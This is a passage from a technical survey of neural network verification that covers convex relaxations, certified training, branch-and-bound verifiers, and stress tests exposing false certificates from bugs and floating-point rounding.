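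It was natural to hope that relaxing enough neurons together would eventually make the method complete. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that it does not, even if the relaxation captures each layer as well as any convex region can. They give a small counterexample in which a first layer with two ReLU units has outputs u₁ and u₂. As the inputs vary over a square, the pair (u₁, u₂) can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2), but when both values are positive their sum is at most 1. The rest of the network computes

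|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

and its smallest value over the reachable pairs is 1. Any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), which no input produces. There the formula gives 0. So the lower bound is at most 0, however carefully the verifier treats the first layer.

Mao and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large. The same limit applies to relaxations that cover any fixed number of consecutive layers, and to networks with other common activation functions. Unlike the argument from complexity theory, this one does not assume that P and NP differ, but it covers only convex relaxations. They also found two ways to make multi-neuron relaxations complete: adding carefully designed neurons that leave the network's function unchanged, or splitting the input set into pieces.

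Joint relaxations also take a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) combine groups of two or three neurons. Their scheme needs 4 joint constraints for each pair, 20 for each group of three and 72 for each group of four, so they choose one small group by estimating which neurons contribute most to the looseness, and leave the others with ordinary lines. In a worked example with five hidden neurons, DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15 and can't prove safety. Adding a few joint constraints raises the bound to 0.1 and completes the proof.

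One experiment changed only the bounds that Marabou, a complete verifier, computes at the start. With a limit of nearly four hours per question, Marabou settled 202 of 344 questions when it began with DeepPoly and 301 when it began with the selective joint bounds. When it generated joint constraints for nearly all the neurons, it settled only 94, because most runs hit the time limit.

Other recent work improves the region instead of the grouping. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who may change an image by a limited total distance, so the allowed images form a ball instead of a box. A method that gives each neuron its own interval has to put a box around the values it is bounding. The corners of a box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. For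 an image of 784 pixels, that is a factor of 28, and the lines have to be valid in all the extra space. Chiu and colleagues call the resulting error *geometric loss*, and they use *functional loss* for the error that remains because lines can't follow a bent function closely, even over the right region.

Besides the usual intervals, their method keeps the ball and the stretched and tilted shape that each layer turns it into, and it lets the slopes adapt to that shape. On a small, normally trained classifier of color photographs, α-CROWN proved 5% of the test images safe. An earlier method from the same group, which kept a cruder shape, proved 34.5%, and the new one proved 51.5%. An attack showed that at most 75.5% of the images could be safe. The network and the specifications stayed the same, so the improvement in the verifier alone moved nearly half of the images from "unknown" to "safe".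 The new method took about 21 seconds per image, and α-CROWN took about 2.

### Why larger input sets and deeper networks are harder

If x in the safe example ranges from −R to R instead of from −1 to 1, the true minimum is still 0.25, but intervals give a lower bound of 0.25 − R and the best lines give 0.25 − R/2. Intervals can therefore prove safety only when R is below 0.25, and lines only when R is below 0.5. A wider input set increases the gap between an unstable unit and its upper line. This gap is largest at z = 0, where it equals u|l|/(u − l). A wider input set can also make more units unstable. If x ranged from 0.1 to 1, both units would always be on and the linear bound would be exact.

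A unit with a wider range can have a smaller gap. Li and colleagues compare a unit whose pre-activation runs from −2 to 18 with one whose pre-activation runs from −4 to 4. The first range is two and a half times as wide, but its largest gap is 1.8, compared with 2 for the second. The upper line is loosest when the range extends far on both sides of zero.

Salman and colleagues' results for the small digit classifier show how quickly this can matter:

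| Allowed change per pixel | Proved safe | Misclassified or attacked | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 73.6% | 10.1% | 16.4% |
| 0.03 | 34.3% | 20.4% | 45.3% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 53.4% | 44.6% |

Increasing the allowed change from 0.02 to 0.03 cut the number of proofs by more than half, while the share of images that failed grew by only ten percentage points. At 0.05, the relaxation proved almost nothing, although the attack failed on nearly half of the images. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that shrinking the input region tightens the linear bounds, which is why verifiers split a region when they can't prove a specification on all of it.

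Deeper networks are harder to bound because each layer's bounds inherit the previous layer's errors. With intervals, this happens even without ReLUs. Suppose each layer rotates a square by 45 degrees. After one layer, the square stands on a corner, and the upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. The next layer turns the real square upright again, but the interval method rotates the box instead and needs a still larger upright box to contain the result. After 20 layers, the real set is the original square, while the computed box is 1,024 times as wide. Lines avoid this particular problem because they follow rotations exactly.

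They still lose accuracy at unstable units, and these losses compound. If the output of the safe example feeds into another ReLU, the real value entering it is always at least 0.25, so the new unit is always on. But the best linear bounds put that value between −0.25 and 1.25, so the verifier has to treat the unit as unstable and give it an upper line. When the real value is 0.25, that line allows an output of up to about 0.42, so the looseness in the first layer has created a new error at a unit that should have added none.

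*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method in which this buildup is easy to see. The method represents a set of values as a center plus a sum of terms that can vary independently. Linear layers and stable units only change the coefficients, while every unstable unit adds a new term to cover its approximation error. The output of a deep network with many unstable units therefore includes many error terms.

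Shmuel and Katz's tests give a rough idea of the size of the effect in trained networks. With DeepPoly's bounds, Marabou settled 97 of 100 questions about a network with five layers of 100 neurons, but only 33 of 100 about one with eight layers of the same width and the same allowed change. The networks may also differ in ways other than depth, so the comparison is only suggestive. With the selective joint bounds, Marabou settled 98 of the 100 questions about the deeper network, so loose starting bounds had caused most of the failures.

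### Training a network to be provable

Two networks can compute the same function and differ in how easy they are to verify. The safe example gives the same output as

ReLU(x) + 0.25

for every x, and for this version even plain intervals find the exact minimum of 0.25. *Certified training* looks for weights that make bounds tight in this way, by including the bounds in the quantity that training minimizes.

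Gowal and colleagues do this with intervals. For each training image, they compute a lower bound on the score of the correct label and upper bounds on the scores of all the others, over every allowed change to the image. They then treat these pessimistic scores as if they were the network's real output, and penalize the network when the correct label doesn't win. The total penalty is

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the pessimistic scores).

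Training begins with κ = 1 and no allowed change, so the network only learns to classify. Gowal and colleagues then gradually lower κ to ½ and raise the allowed change to its target, because training was unstable without this schedule. The network adapts until its interval bounds, which are usually very loose, become fairly tight. The bounds need to be quick to compute because training recomputes them at every step.

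In Salman and colleagues' tests, the training method mattered more than the choice between a fast relaxation and the best one. They compared two digit classifiers of the same design, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The triangle relaxation left 45.7% of the test images undecided for the classifier trained on images altered by an attack, but only 3.9% for the one trained against the bounds of a linear relaxation.

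The second network made mistakes on 4.1% of unaltered test images, compared with 3.3% for the first and 2.1% for a normally trained one. This error rate rose steeply when networks were trained for larger changes, to 15.7% at 0.2 per pixel and 39.2% at 0.3. Larger networks and a better procedure reduced these errors considerably. Gowal and colleagues trained a digit classifier with intervals and proved that it was both correct and robust to changes of up to 0.3 on all but 8.05% of the test images. On color photographs, a much harder task, they could prove this for only about a third of the images, with changes of up to 8/255.

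Certified training can also affect which verifiers can prove a network safe. Gowal and colleagues note that earlier networks trained against a particular verifier's bounds were often provable only with that verifier, so they scored all their own networks with a complete verifier. An "unknown" from a different incomplete verifier would have been weak evidence against one of those earlier networks.

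Researchers disagree about how much of the accuracy loss is unavoidable. The absolute value of x equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but when x ranges from −1 to 1, interval bounds on this sum allow values up to 2, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues report an earlier proof that no ReLU network computes this function with exact interval bounds on every input range. Training that rewards tight interval bounds therefore pushes networks away from functions that might classify better. But Baader and colleagues also report that some ReLU network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, with nearly exact interval bounds. Such networks may be very large, and training isn't guaranteed to find them.

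In practice, training with plain intervals has usually worked better than training with tighter relaxations, even though tighter relaxations would penalize the network less for errors that aren't real. Baader and colleagues cite research that found the tighter relaxations harder to optimize during training, and suggest that solving this problem could lead to more accurate provable networks.

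## Proofs by splitting the problem, with attacks built in

Bounds that are too loose on a whole input set are often tight enough on its parts. Most complete verifiers therefore use *branch and bound*, which splits the input set wherever the bounds fail and bounds each part separately. The same loop can search for violations, so a single run may end in a certificate, a counterexample or, if time runs out, "unknown".

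### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of open regions, which at first contains only X, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a region from the list and attack it. If the attack finds an input that violates the specification on the real network, return "unsafe" with that input.
2. Compute a lower bound on the output over the region.
3. If the bound is above 0, the region is safe. Close it and go back to step 1.
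4. If not, run the real network on the input where the relaxed output is lowest. If that input is a violation, return "unsafe".
5. Otherwise, split the region in two and put both parts on the list.

Once the list is empty, every part of X is safe and the verifier returns "safe". Some tools attack only once, at the start. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) introduced Charon, a verifier that attacks every region.

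In the earlier safe example, f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) + 0.25 for x between −1 and 1, the attack finds nothing and the best linear bound is −0.25, so the verifier splits the range at x = 0. Neither half has an unstable unit, so the bounds are exact. Both equal 0.25, so the verifier returns "safe" after one split. If the constant were −0.1, the attack would end the run in step 1, because every input up to 0.1 would be a violation.

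### What to split, and why the tree grows

Splitting input ranges works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. A 784-pixel image has far too many, since halving each pixel's range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ regions.

Verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually split on the sign of an unstable unit's pre-activation z. In one region z ≥ 0 and in the other z < 0, so the unit is stable in both and needs no relaxation. Once the verifier has split every unstable unit, the network is linear on each region and the verifier can compute its minimum there exactly, which makes the method complete.

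Input splitting, by contrast, may never finish. If a network's lowest output is exactly 0, the verifier can keep splitting the region around the input that produces it without ever determining whether the network is safe. Charon avoids this by also returning "unsafe" when it finds an input within a small margin δ of a violation. An "unsafe" verdict can therefore be a false alarm, but only when the input is within that margin.

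When a neural network controls a physical system in a feedback loop, a verifier can split the ranges of state variables, such as position or speed, as well as the network's units. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) unrolls the loop into one long graph with a copy of the network for each time step, then makes both kinds of split. Splitting the state ranges tightens the linear bounds on the equations of motion.

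Every split replaces one open region with two. If the bounds close no regions, 20 rounds of splitting produce about a million regions and 40 rounds about a trillion. With n unstable units there can be 2ⁿ regions, one for each on/off pattern behind the hardness results. In practice, the number of regions stays manageable only when the bounds close regions early.

Splitting a region rarely lowers the bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded the search trees of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on five image classifiers. Between 96.6% and 99.9% of the steps from a region to one of its parts raised the bound or left it the same. Because the bound so rarely falls, they make several splits at once, skip the regions in between, and search for the depth at which the bound crosses 0. This cut the average verification time by 17%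 to 30%.

### Using the split in the bounds

A split adds a constraint, such as 2x ≥ 0, that plain bound propagation can't use. To see the effect, suppose the verifier splits the example on the unit ReLU(2x) instead of on x. In the region where this unit is on, it equals 2x. The other unit keeps its upper line, (x + 1)/2, so

f(x) ≥ 2x − (x + 1)/2 + 0.25 = 1.5x − 0.25.

Over the original range, this falls to −1.75, which is worse than the bound before the split. The minimum is at x = −1, which is outside the region.

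β-CROWN, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. Since 2x is never negative in this region, subtracting β × 2x can only lower the right-hand side, and the bound stays valid:

f(x) ≥ (1.5 − 2β)x − 0.25.

With β = 0.75 the terms in x cancel, leaving −0.25. In a real network the verifier adjusts the multipliers and slopes together, and any allowed values of either give a valid bound. If a region's splits contradict each other, so that no input satisfies all its constraints, the verifier can also use the multipliers to raise the bound there without limit and close the region.

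Older verifiers handled split constraints with linear programs, which give good bounds but are slow. Wang and colleagues compared a verifier of this kind with β-CROWN, which ran on a graphics processor. They tested both on 100 questions about a classifier of color photographs, with a limit of one hour per question. The linear-program verifier explored about 1,000 branches per question and ran out of time on 36 questions. β-CROWN explored about 208,000 branches per question and ran out of time on 3. The average time fell from 2,368 seconds to 118, so in this case it was better to compute many bounds quickly than to compute fewer bounds slowly.

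The bound of −0.25 in the example is still too low, because the upper line for ReLU(x) still assumes that x can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use the constraints to shrink the input range itself. From 2x ≥ 0 it follows that x lies between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x) is always on and the bound becomes exact. The region where ReLU(2x) is off works the same way:

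| Use of the split on ReLU(2x) | Lower bound, unit on | Lower bound, unit off |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the unit as linear, ignore the constraint | −1.75 | −0.75 |
| Add a multiplier (β-CROWN) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Shrink the range of x (clipping) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A verifier could instead recompute every unit's limits from scratch after each split, but Zhou and colleagues report that for one network this takes 10 seconds per region, compared with 0.3 seconds for shrinking the input box and reusing stored lines.

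Clipping also makes use of failed bounds. Before any split, a slope of 1 gives the bound 1.5x − 0.25 on the whole range. Its minimum of −1.75 was the worst in the earlier comparison, but the bound is above 0 wherever x is greater than 1/6. This proves that part of the range and leaves only −1 to 1/6. On this shorter range, the upper line for ReLU(x) drops to (x + 1)/7, and the best lower bound is 0.25 − 1/7, or about 0.11. This is above 0, so the proof is complete without a split. The slope of ¼ gave the best overall bound, but it would have proved no part of the range because its bound is −0.25 everywhere.

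On one benchmark of control problems, clipping reduced the number of regions from 142 million to 5.3 million. The total time fell only from 115 seconds to 84, because each region took more work. On another benchmark the number of regions halved but the time rose from 1,581 seconds to 2,846. Clipping helped most on the hardest problems. For a stability property of a quadrotor controller, α,β-CROWN didn't finish within three days, while the version with clipping finished in 22 hours after examining more than a billion regions.

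*Cutting planes* reduce the need to split. A solver can describe each unstable unit with a switch that is 0 for off and 1 for on. The relaxation also allows values in between, which lets in fake activations. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every real on/off setting satisfies but some in-between settings violate. In the example, ReLU(2x) ≥ 2 ReLU(x) is such an inequality, and adding it proves safety without a split, just as relaxing the two units together did. Multi-neuron relaxations are a restricted form of the same idea, mostly limited to units in one layer or two adjacent layers.

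*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended β-CROWN to accept cuts that involve any units in any layers. The resulting verifier, GCP-CROWN, gets the cuts from a commercial optimization solver, which runs on ordinary processors while branch and bound runs on a graphics processor. The cuts hold on all of X, so they are valid in every region. On the 100 photograph questions, the average number of branches fell from about 208,000 to 2,600, the average time fell from 118 seconds to 4, and no question timed out. On a deeper network that β-CROWN already handled easily, the number of branches rose from 41 to 111, but the time still fell slightly.

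### When time runs out

When a complete verifier runs out of time with regions still open, it returns "unknown", but more time may still settle the question because branch and bound can resume from those regions. Running CROWN for longer on the same specification would give the same loose bound.

An unfinished tree still gives partial results. Each closed region has its own certificate, which stays valid whatever happens in the other regions. If the verifier in the example stopped after closing the half with x ≤ 0, it would have proved that half safe and left the other half open. The lowest bound among all the regions is also a valid lower bound for the whole of X. If this bound has risen from −0.25 to −0.05, the verifier has proved a weaker specification, that no input in X can give an output below −0.05.

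Closed regions are easy to describe when the splits are on inputs. When the splits are on units, a region might be "all images in X that turn unit 12 on and unit 40 off", which is hard for a person to interpret. But running the network once on an image still shows which region the image is in, and so whether the certificate covers it. The number of closed regions is a poor measure of how much of X they cover, because a region closed after one split may contain half the inputs, while one closed after 20 splits may contain hardly any.

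Closed regions can also be useful in later runs. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record each combination of on/off settings that the verifier has shown to contain no violation. If a combination contains none when each pixel can change by up to 0.012, it contains none at 0.01 either, since the smaller set lies inside the larger one. Their verifier can therefore skip that combination at 0.01 when searching for the largest safe change around an image. Reusing these results made sequences of related checks up to 1.9 times faster. The results carry over only from larger input sets to smaller ones, because a larger set may contain new violations.

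Stopping early can leave few images undecided. Wang and colleagues tested 200 images on a digit classifier trained against attacks, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. Bound propagation alone proved 1% safe. Branch and bound with β-CROWN proved 70.5% safe, in about 21 seconds per image. An attack showed that at most 76.5% could be safe, which left 12 images undecided. By 2025, Zhou and colleagues had reduced the number undecided to one by combining clipping with cutting planes. On a larger classifier of color photographs, the same combination still left 27 of 200 images undecided.

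### Proofs and attacks guide each other

Splitting helps attacks as well as proofs. An attack that follows the network's gradient can get stuck at an input that is worse than its neighbors but still safe. A smaller region has fewer such inputs, so the attack is more likely to find a violation if there is one.

A failed attack still yields the input that came closest to a violation. Charon uses this input to choose the kind of relaxation for its proof attempt and the place to split. Anderson and colleagues tuned the rules for these choices automatically on a set of training problems, then applied them to new ones. Charon solved 2.6 times as many benchmark problems as ReluVal, an earlier verifier that splits input ranges, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

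Failed bounds can also show where an attack is most likely to succeed. Basic branch and bound takes regions in the order in which it created them. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, start with the most suspicious ones instead. Their tool, Oliva, scores each open region by

λ × (number of splits so far / number of units) + (1 − λ) × (bound / lowest bound),

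with λ = ½ by default. A very negative bound makes a region more suspicious. So does a failure after many splits, since less of the failure can then be due to the relaxation. One version of Oliva always follows the highest score. The other sometimes picks a less suspicious region at random, mostly early in the run, in case the scores are misleading.

On 690 questions about five image classifiers, each with a 1,000-second limit, Oliva ranged from about 50 times slower to 80 times faster than the same verifier without the ordering, with a median speed-up of about 2.2 times. The gains came on networks that had a violation. On safe networks, Oliva took about as long as the basic method. This is expected, because a single violation ends the search, while a proof has to close every region regardless of order. Oliva also solved more questions than α,β-CROWN, but both ran on an eight-core processor,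 and α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors.

Besides choosing which region to examine next, the verifier must choose which unit to split. The input that gives the relaxation its worst output is a useful guide. Li and colleagues measure how far each unstable unit's upper line lies above the unit's true value at that input. They multiply this gap by the unit's influence on the bound and split the unit with the highest score. They leave out errors from lower lines because the verifier can already reduce those by adjusting the lines' slopes.

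In the example, the triangle relaxation has its worst output at x = 0. ReLU(x) has weight −1, and its upper line is 0.5 too high there, so its score is 0.5. ReLU(2x) has a positive weight and scores 0. The method therefore splits on ReLU(x). Where that unit is on, the bound is 2ax − x + 0.25, which equals 0.25 when a = ½. Where it is off, a slope of 0 gives a bound of 0.25. This split is the better choice because it proves both halves without multipliers or clipping, whereas the split on ReLU(2x) also needed clipping.

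The results on trained networks were mixed. On a deep photograph classifier, the method needed an average of 8 branches, compared with 1,699 for a standard rule that estimates how much each split will improve the bound. On a wide classifier, the average rose from about 33,500 to 52,900, but the median fell from 5 to 4, so a few very hard questions account for the increase. Measuring a unit's influence on the real network instead of on the relaxation was far worse, with an average of more than 300,000 branches on the deep classifier. The real network's slopes are a poor guide to the relaxation's errors, which had caused the proof to fail.

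A verifier can also try several splits, compute the resulting bounds, and keep the best. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added this kind of lookahead to Marabou and α,β-CROWN and solved up to 57% more questions. However, each decision takes longer. On the deep classifier, Li and colleagues found that an existing lookahead rule needed only 6 branches on average but took 10.3 seconds, compared with 7.1 seconds for their own rule.

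### The same loop in software verification

Li and colleagues present their method as a form of *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, which researchers developed for checking hardware and software. A tool checks a simplified model of a program that allows everything the program can do and possibly more. If the model has a path to an error, the tool tries to follow that path in the real program. If it succeeds, it has found a bug. If not, the point where the path fails shows which detail the model is missing, and the tool adds that detail and checks again. In a neural network verifier, the relaxation is the simplified model and splitting adds the missing detail.

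Beckman, Nori and colleagues (2008), in *Proofs from Tests*, built ordinary test runs into this loop. Their algorithm, DASH, finds a path through the simplified model to an error, and the furthest point on that path that any test has reached. It then tries to construct a test that goes one step further. If it succeeds, repeating the process may eventually produce a test that reaches the error and exposes a bug. If no such test exists, DASH uses the reason to refine the model and rule out that step. Once the model has no path left to the error, the program is safe.

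## Stress tests of the tools: false certificates and false alarms

Bugs and rounding errors can make a verifier that is sound in theory issue false certificates, and a true certificate can mislead if the specification leaves out an important requirement. "Unsafe" verdicts can also be wrong, but people usually find those errors sooner.

### Planted violations

Testing a verifier for false certificates requires specifications that the tester knows to be false. The violations must also be hard to find, because many verifiers begin with an attack and would catch obvious ones before reaching the proof step. Researchers have mostly compared verifiers with each other instead, which exposes a false certificate only if another tool finds a violation. At VNN-COMP 2023, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, Marabou certified every question in a set about vision transformers. No competitor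 found a violation, and it emerged only later that a problem with an external solver had made Marabou's certificates unsound.

*SoundnessBench* gets around this by planting violations and hiding them from attacks. It trained 26 small networks on random data with two possible labels. For ten inputs per network, it picked a point near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to give the wrong label there by a very small margin, while training it to resist attacks everywhere else. It then ran far stronger attacks than verifiers normally use and kept only the 206 of 260 violations that these attacks missed. *SoundnessBench* measured how close the planted points were to correctly labeled inputs on two of the networks. The average distance was less than 0.001, although the specification allowed changes of 0.2 or 0.5.

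Any "safe" verdict on one of the 206 specifications is a false certificate:

| Verifier | False certificates | Specifications it could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 206 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |

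None of the errors involved the most common designs, fully connected and plain convolutional ReLU networks. Marabou failed on transformers and on a network with a smooth activation function, and its developers suspect the cause is how it communicates with a commercial solver. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same two networks, both of which use average pooling, where a small window slides over an image and each patch is replaced with its average. Both verifiers rely on a library called auto_LiRPA, which calculated bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. When a network moved it by a different distance, the library gave wrong bounds without any warning. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

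Agreement between those two verifiers would therefore have confirmed nothing, since they shared the faulty code.

The counts in the table don't measure how often verifiers err in everyday use, because every specification in the test was false and attacks had already failed on all of them. A verifier with the same bug would give a correct verdict, by luck, on any true specification. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, a platform for analyzing C code. Fuzzing also exposed soundness bugs in commercial tools that engineers trust when they approve hardware designs. The paper's author, who helped find some of these bugs, remains unsure how dangerous they are. A bug does harm only if it coincides with a real violation that nobody finds by other means.

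### Verifiers that read the program

Neural network verifiers analyze a description of a network's layers and weights, while general software verifiers can analyze the C program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 C programs that range from single activation functions to whole networks. They knew most of the correct answers in advance because they had either tested every case or built the network to have a known answer. Each verifier had 15 minutes per program.

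Of the 7,296 verdicts, 11% were correct, 3% were wrong and the rest were inconclusive. The 3% looks small mainly because the tools so seldom gave an answer. When they did answer "safe" or "unsafe", they were wrong 22% of the time, and almost always by raising a false alarm:

| Verdict | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 255 | 10 | 4% |
| "Unsafe" | 538 | 215 | 29% |

All ten false certificates came from one tool, PeSCo, on networks that encode logical formulas, much like those in the hardness proofs. Three tools raised all the false alarms, and one of them, CBMC, raised 121. Many of these errors involved mathematical functions such as tanh, whose code the tools did not have. When the researchers supplied the missing code, CBMC and Pinaka made almost no errors on the affected programs. But two other tools, which had rarely given answers on these programs before,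 gave mostly wrong ones.

ESBMC gave 162 answers without an error, the best record in the test. (The researchers all help develop ESBMC, but they ran it unmodified.) However, a clean record for one version of a verifier is weak evidence about the next. A faulty proof algorithm had entered ESBMC around 2022 and went unnoticed until the first NeuroCodeBench exposed it, after which the number of wrong answers fell from 295 to zero. The 2025 version then answered 231 questions correctly but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version answered 114 correctly with no errors.

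### Rounding

The usual 64-bit number format can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but the next number it can represent is 2⁵³ + 2. A computer therefore rounds 2⁵³ + 1, typically to 2⁵³, and the order of a sum changes its result:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Each unit in a neural network may add up hundreds of terms. The order in which they are added depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network handles at once. On parallel hardware, this order can change from one run to the next.

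A property that holds for real numbers can fail under rounding, even for a single activation function. A verifier that reasons about real numbers can correctly prove that SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, Manino and colleagues found that SoftSign gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that this isn't enough. Suppose a verifier bounds the sum above in the order (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1. Every step is exact, so its lower and upper limits are both 1, the same answer as on paper. If the deployed network adds the same terms in the other order, it gets 0, outside the verifier's limits.

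The general theorem applies to any environment that uses standard floating-point numbers and might add terms in any order. In every such environment, some sum can produce a result outside the limits that a verifier computes using one particular order. So a verifier that is sound for the ideal network may not be sound for the deployed one. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because the verifier would still be analyzing the ideal network. A verifier could compute a valid lower limit by using the order that gives the lowest result, but sorting the terms by size doesn't always produce that order, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Every verifier they tested missed some behavior that they had planted in a network.

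Rounding errors inside the verifier can also make its results wrong. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker can design a network whose real robustness differs radically from what a leading complete verifier computes. Very small changes to the network's weights defeat this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

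Both studies used networks designed to mislead. In an ordinary network, rounding usually shifts the output only slightly, so it matters mainly when the certified margin is close to 0. A user has more reason to worry about a network from a source they don't trust.

### Certificates for the wrong statement

A certificate can be true and still mislead if the specification doesn't match what its writer meant. The verifier worked correctly, but a reader who relies on the certificate is no better off than with a false one.

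Some of these errors arise when people translate a requirement into a form that a verifier accepts. Cordeiro and colleagues find that neither VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification questions, nor ONNX, the standard format for networks, has a formal definition of what its expressions mean. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations, in a single sentence without a formula. A robustness property that takes one line in mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. The user also has to negate the property by hand, because VNN-LIB describes violations rather than safe behavior.

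Somebody also has to connect the network's numbers to the physical world. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, for example, must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In a verifier, this property becomes a set of limits on five numbers. If somebody entered an angle in degrees where the network expects radians, the verifier could prove the property for situations that never occur. Cordeiro and colleagues call this distance between the problem and its numerical encoding the *embedding gap*.

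*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes similar mismatches between the network that runs and the copy given to the verifier. Some export tools record the operations in a single run, so they can miss any part of the program that the run didn't use. The two versions may also treat the edges of an image differently, or let a transformer attend to different positions. The verifier would then certify a different computation from the one deployed.

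Two newer specification languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, aim to prevent translation errors. Users write a requirement once, in compact mathematical notation, and the software produces the long queries. CAISAR can send the same requirement to many verifiers. Vehicle checks that input and output sizes match, and can use the verification result in a proof about the larger system. Neither can detect when a user has specified the wrong requirement.

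### Checking the proof

Users don't have to trust a verifier if it writes out its proof for a separate program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a format for this: a copy of the verifier's search tree, with a list of numbers for each closed region. Take the safe example from earlier, f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) + 0.25, and split it at x = 0. A violation with x ≥ 0 would have to satisfy both

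−x ≤ 0 and x + 0.25 ≤ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0.25 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The proof for this region is the pair of multipliers (1, 1), meaning that the checker multiplies each inequality by 1 and adds them. When x ≤ 0 the output is always 0.25, so a violation would again require 0.25 ≤ 0. The checker confirms that the two regions cover the whole range and redoes the additions. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

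Such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, and a linear-programming solver can produce them as it works. But the proof can be very large because it needs an entry for every region. For the quadrotor controller in the previous examples, it would need more than a billion entries.

Most verifiers don't produce proofs, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) offers a way to use them anyway. The method replaces the network with a simpler one that allows at least the same outputs, which any verifier can then check. A proof-producing verifier repeats the check only if the verdict is "safe". The finished proof has two parts, one showing that the simpler network allows every output the original does and one showing that the simpler network meets the specification.

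The checker is itself a program, so it may have bugs. George and colleagues built theirs in Lean, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. They do not trust outside verifiers, so Lean checks each certificate against a formal definition of the network. They use the same definition to run the network. They did not prove that the graphics-processor code is correct, so a network run on a graphics processor could still behave differently from the definition.

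*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that checks a verifier's rules before anyone uses them. To check the upper line for an unstable ReLU, u(z − l)/(u − l), ProveSound uses a solver to look for values of l, u and z that would put the ReLU above the line. If there are none, the rule is sound for every network, whatever its depth. People have to write the rules in a special language, because the libraries that implement them are too complicated to verify directly. ProveSound could therefore confirm that a rule is correct but miss a programming error in a library that implements it, such as auto_LiRPA.

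None of this solves the problem of rounding in deployment. *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if the network always adds its terms in one fixed order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. But such a certificate depends on every detail of the setup, so a new processor or library could invalidate it. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every value with the same number of digits after the point, is another option because its rounding errors have a known limit.

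One could also verify the deployed program itself, but the software verifiers that Manino and colleagues tested can't yet do this for networks of a useful size. Of 331 questions about fairly small networks from VNN-COMP, CBMC answered 80 correctly and the other seven tools answered none.

| Source of the error | Proof checker | Automated check of the rules | Fixed order of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
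| Unsound mathematical rule | Catches it | Catches it | No help |
| Bug in the verifier's code | Catches it | No help | No help |
| Rounding inside the verifier | Catches it if the checker's own arithmetic is safe | No help | No help |
| Rounding in the deployed network | Only if the checker models that arithmetic | No help | Prevents it if the verifier follows the same order |
| Wrong specification | No help | No help | No help |

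### Violations that disappear or don't count

A tool will raise false alarms if it reports violations from loose bounds alone, without running the real network on the suspicious input. Its users can run the network on that input themselves.

Manino and colleagues converted the networks to C and reran the reported counterexamples for 208 specifications that VNN-COMP verifiers had reported as false. In 206 cases, the C version still violated the specification. In the other two, none of the eleven reported counterexamples produced a violation in C, although others may exist.

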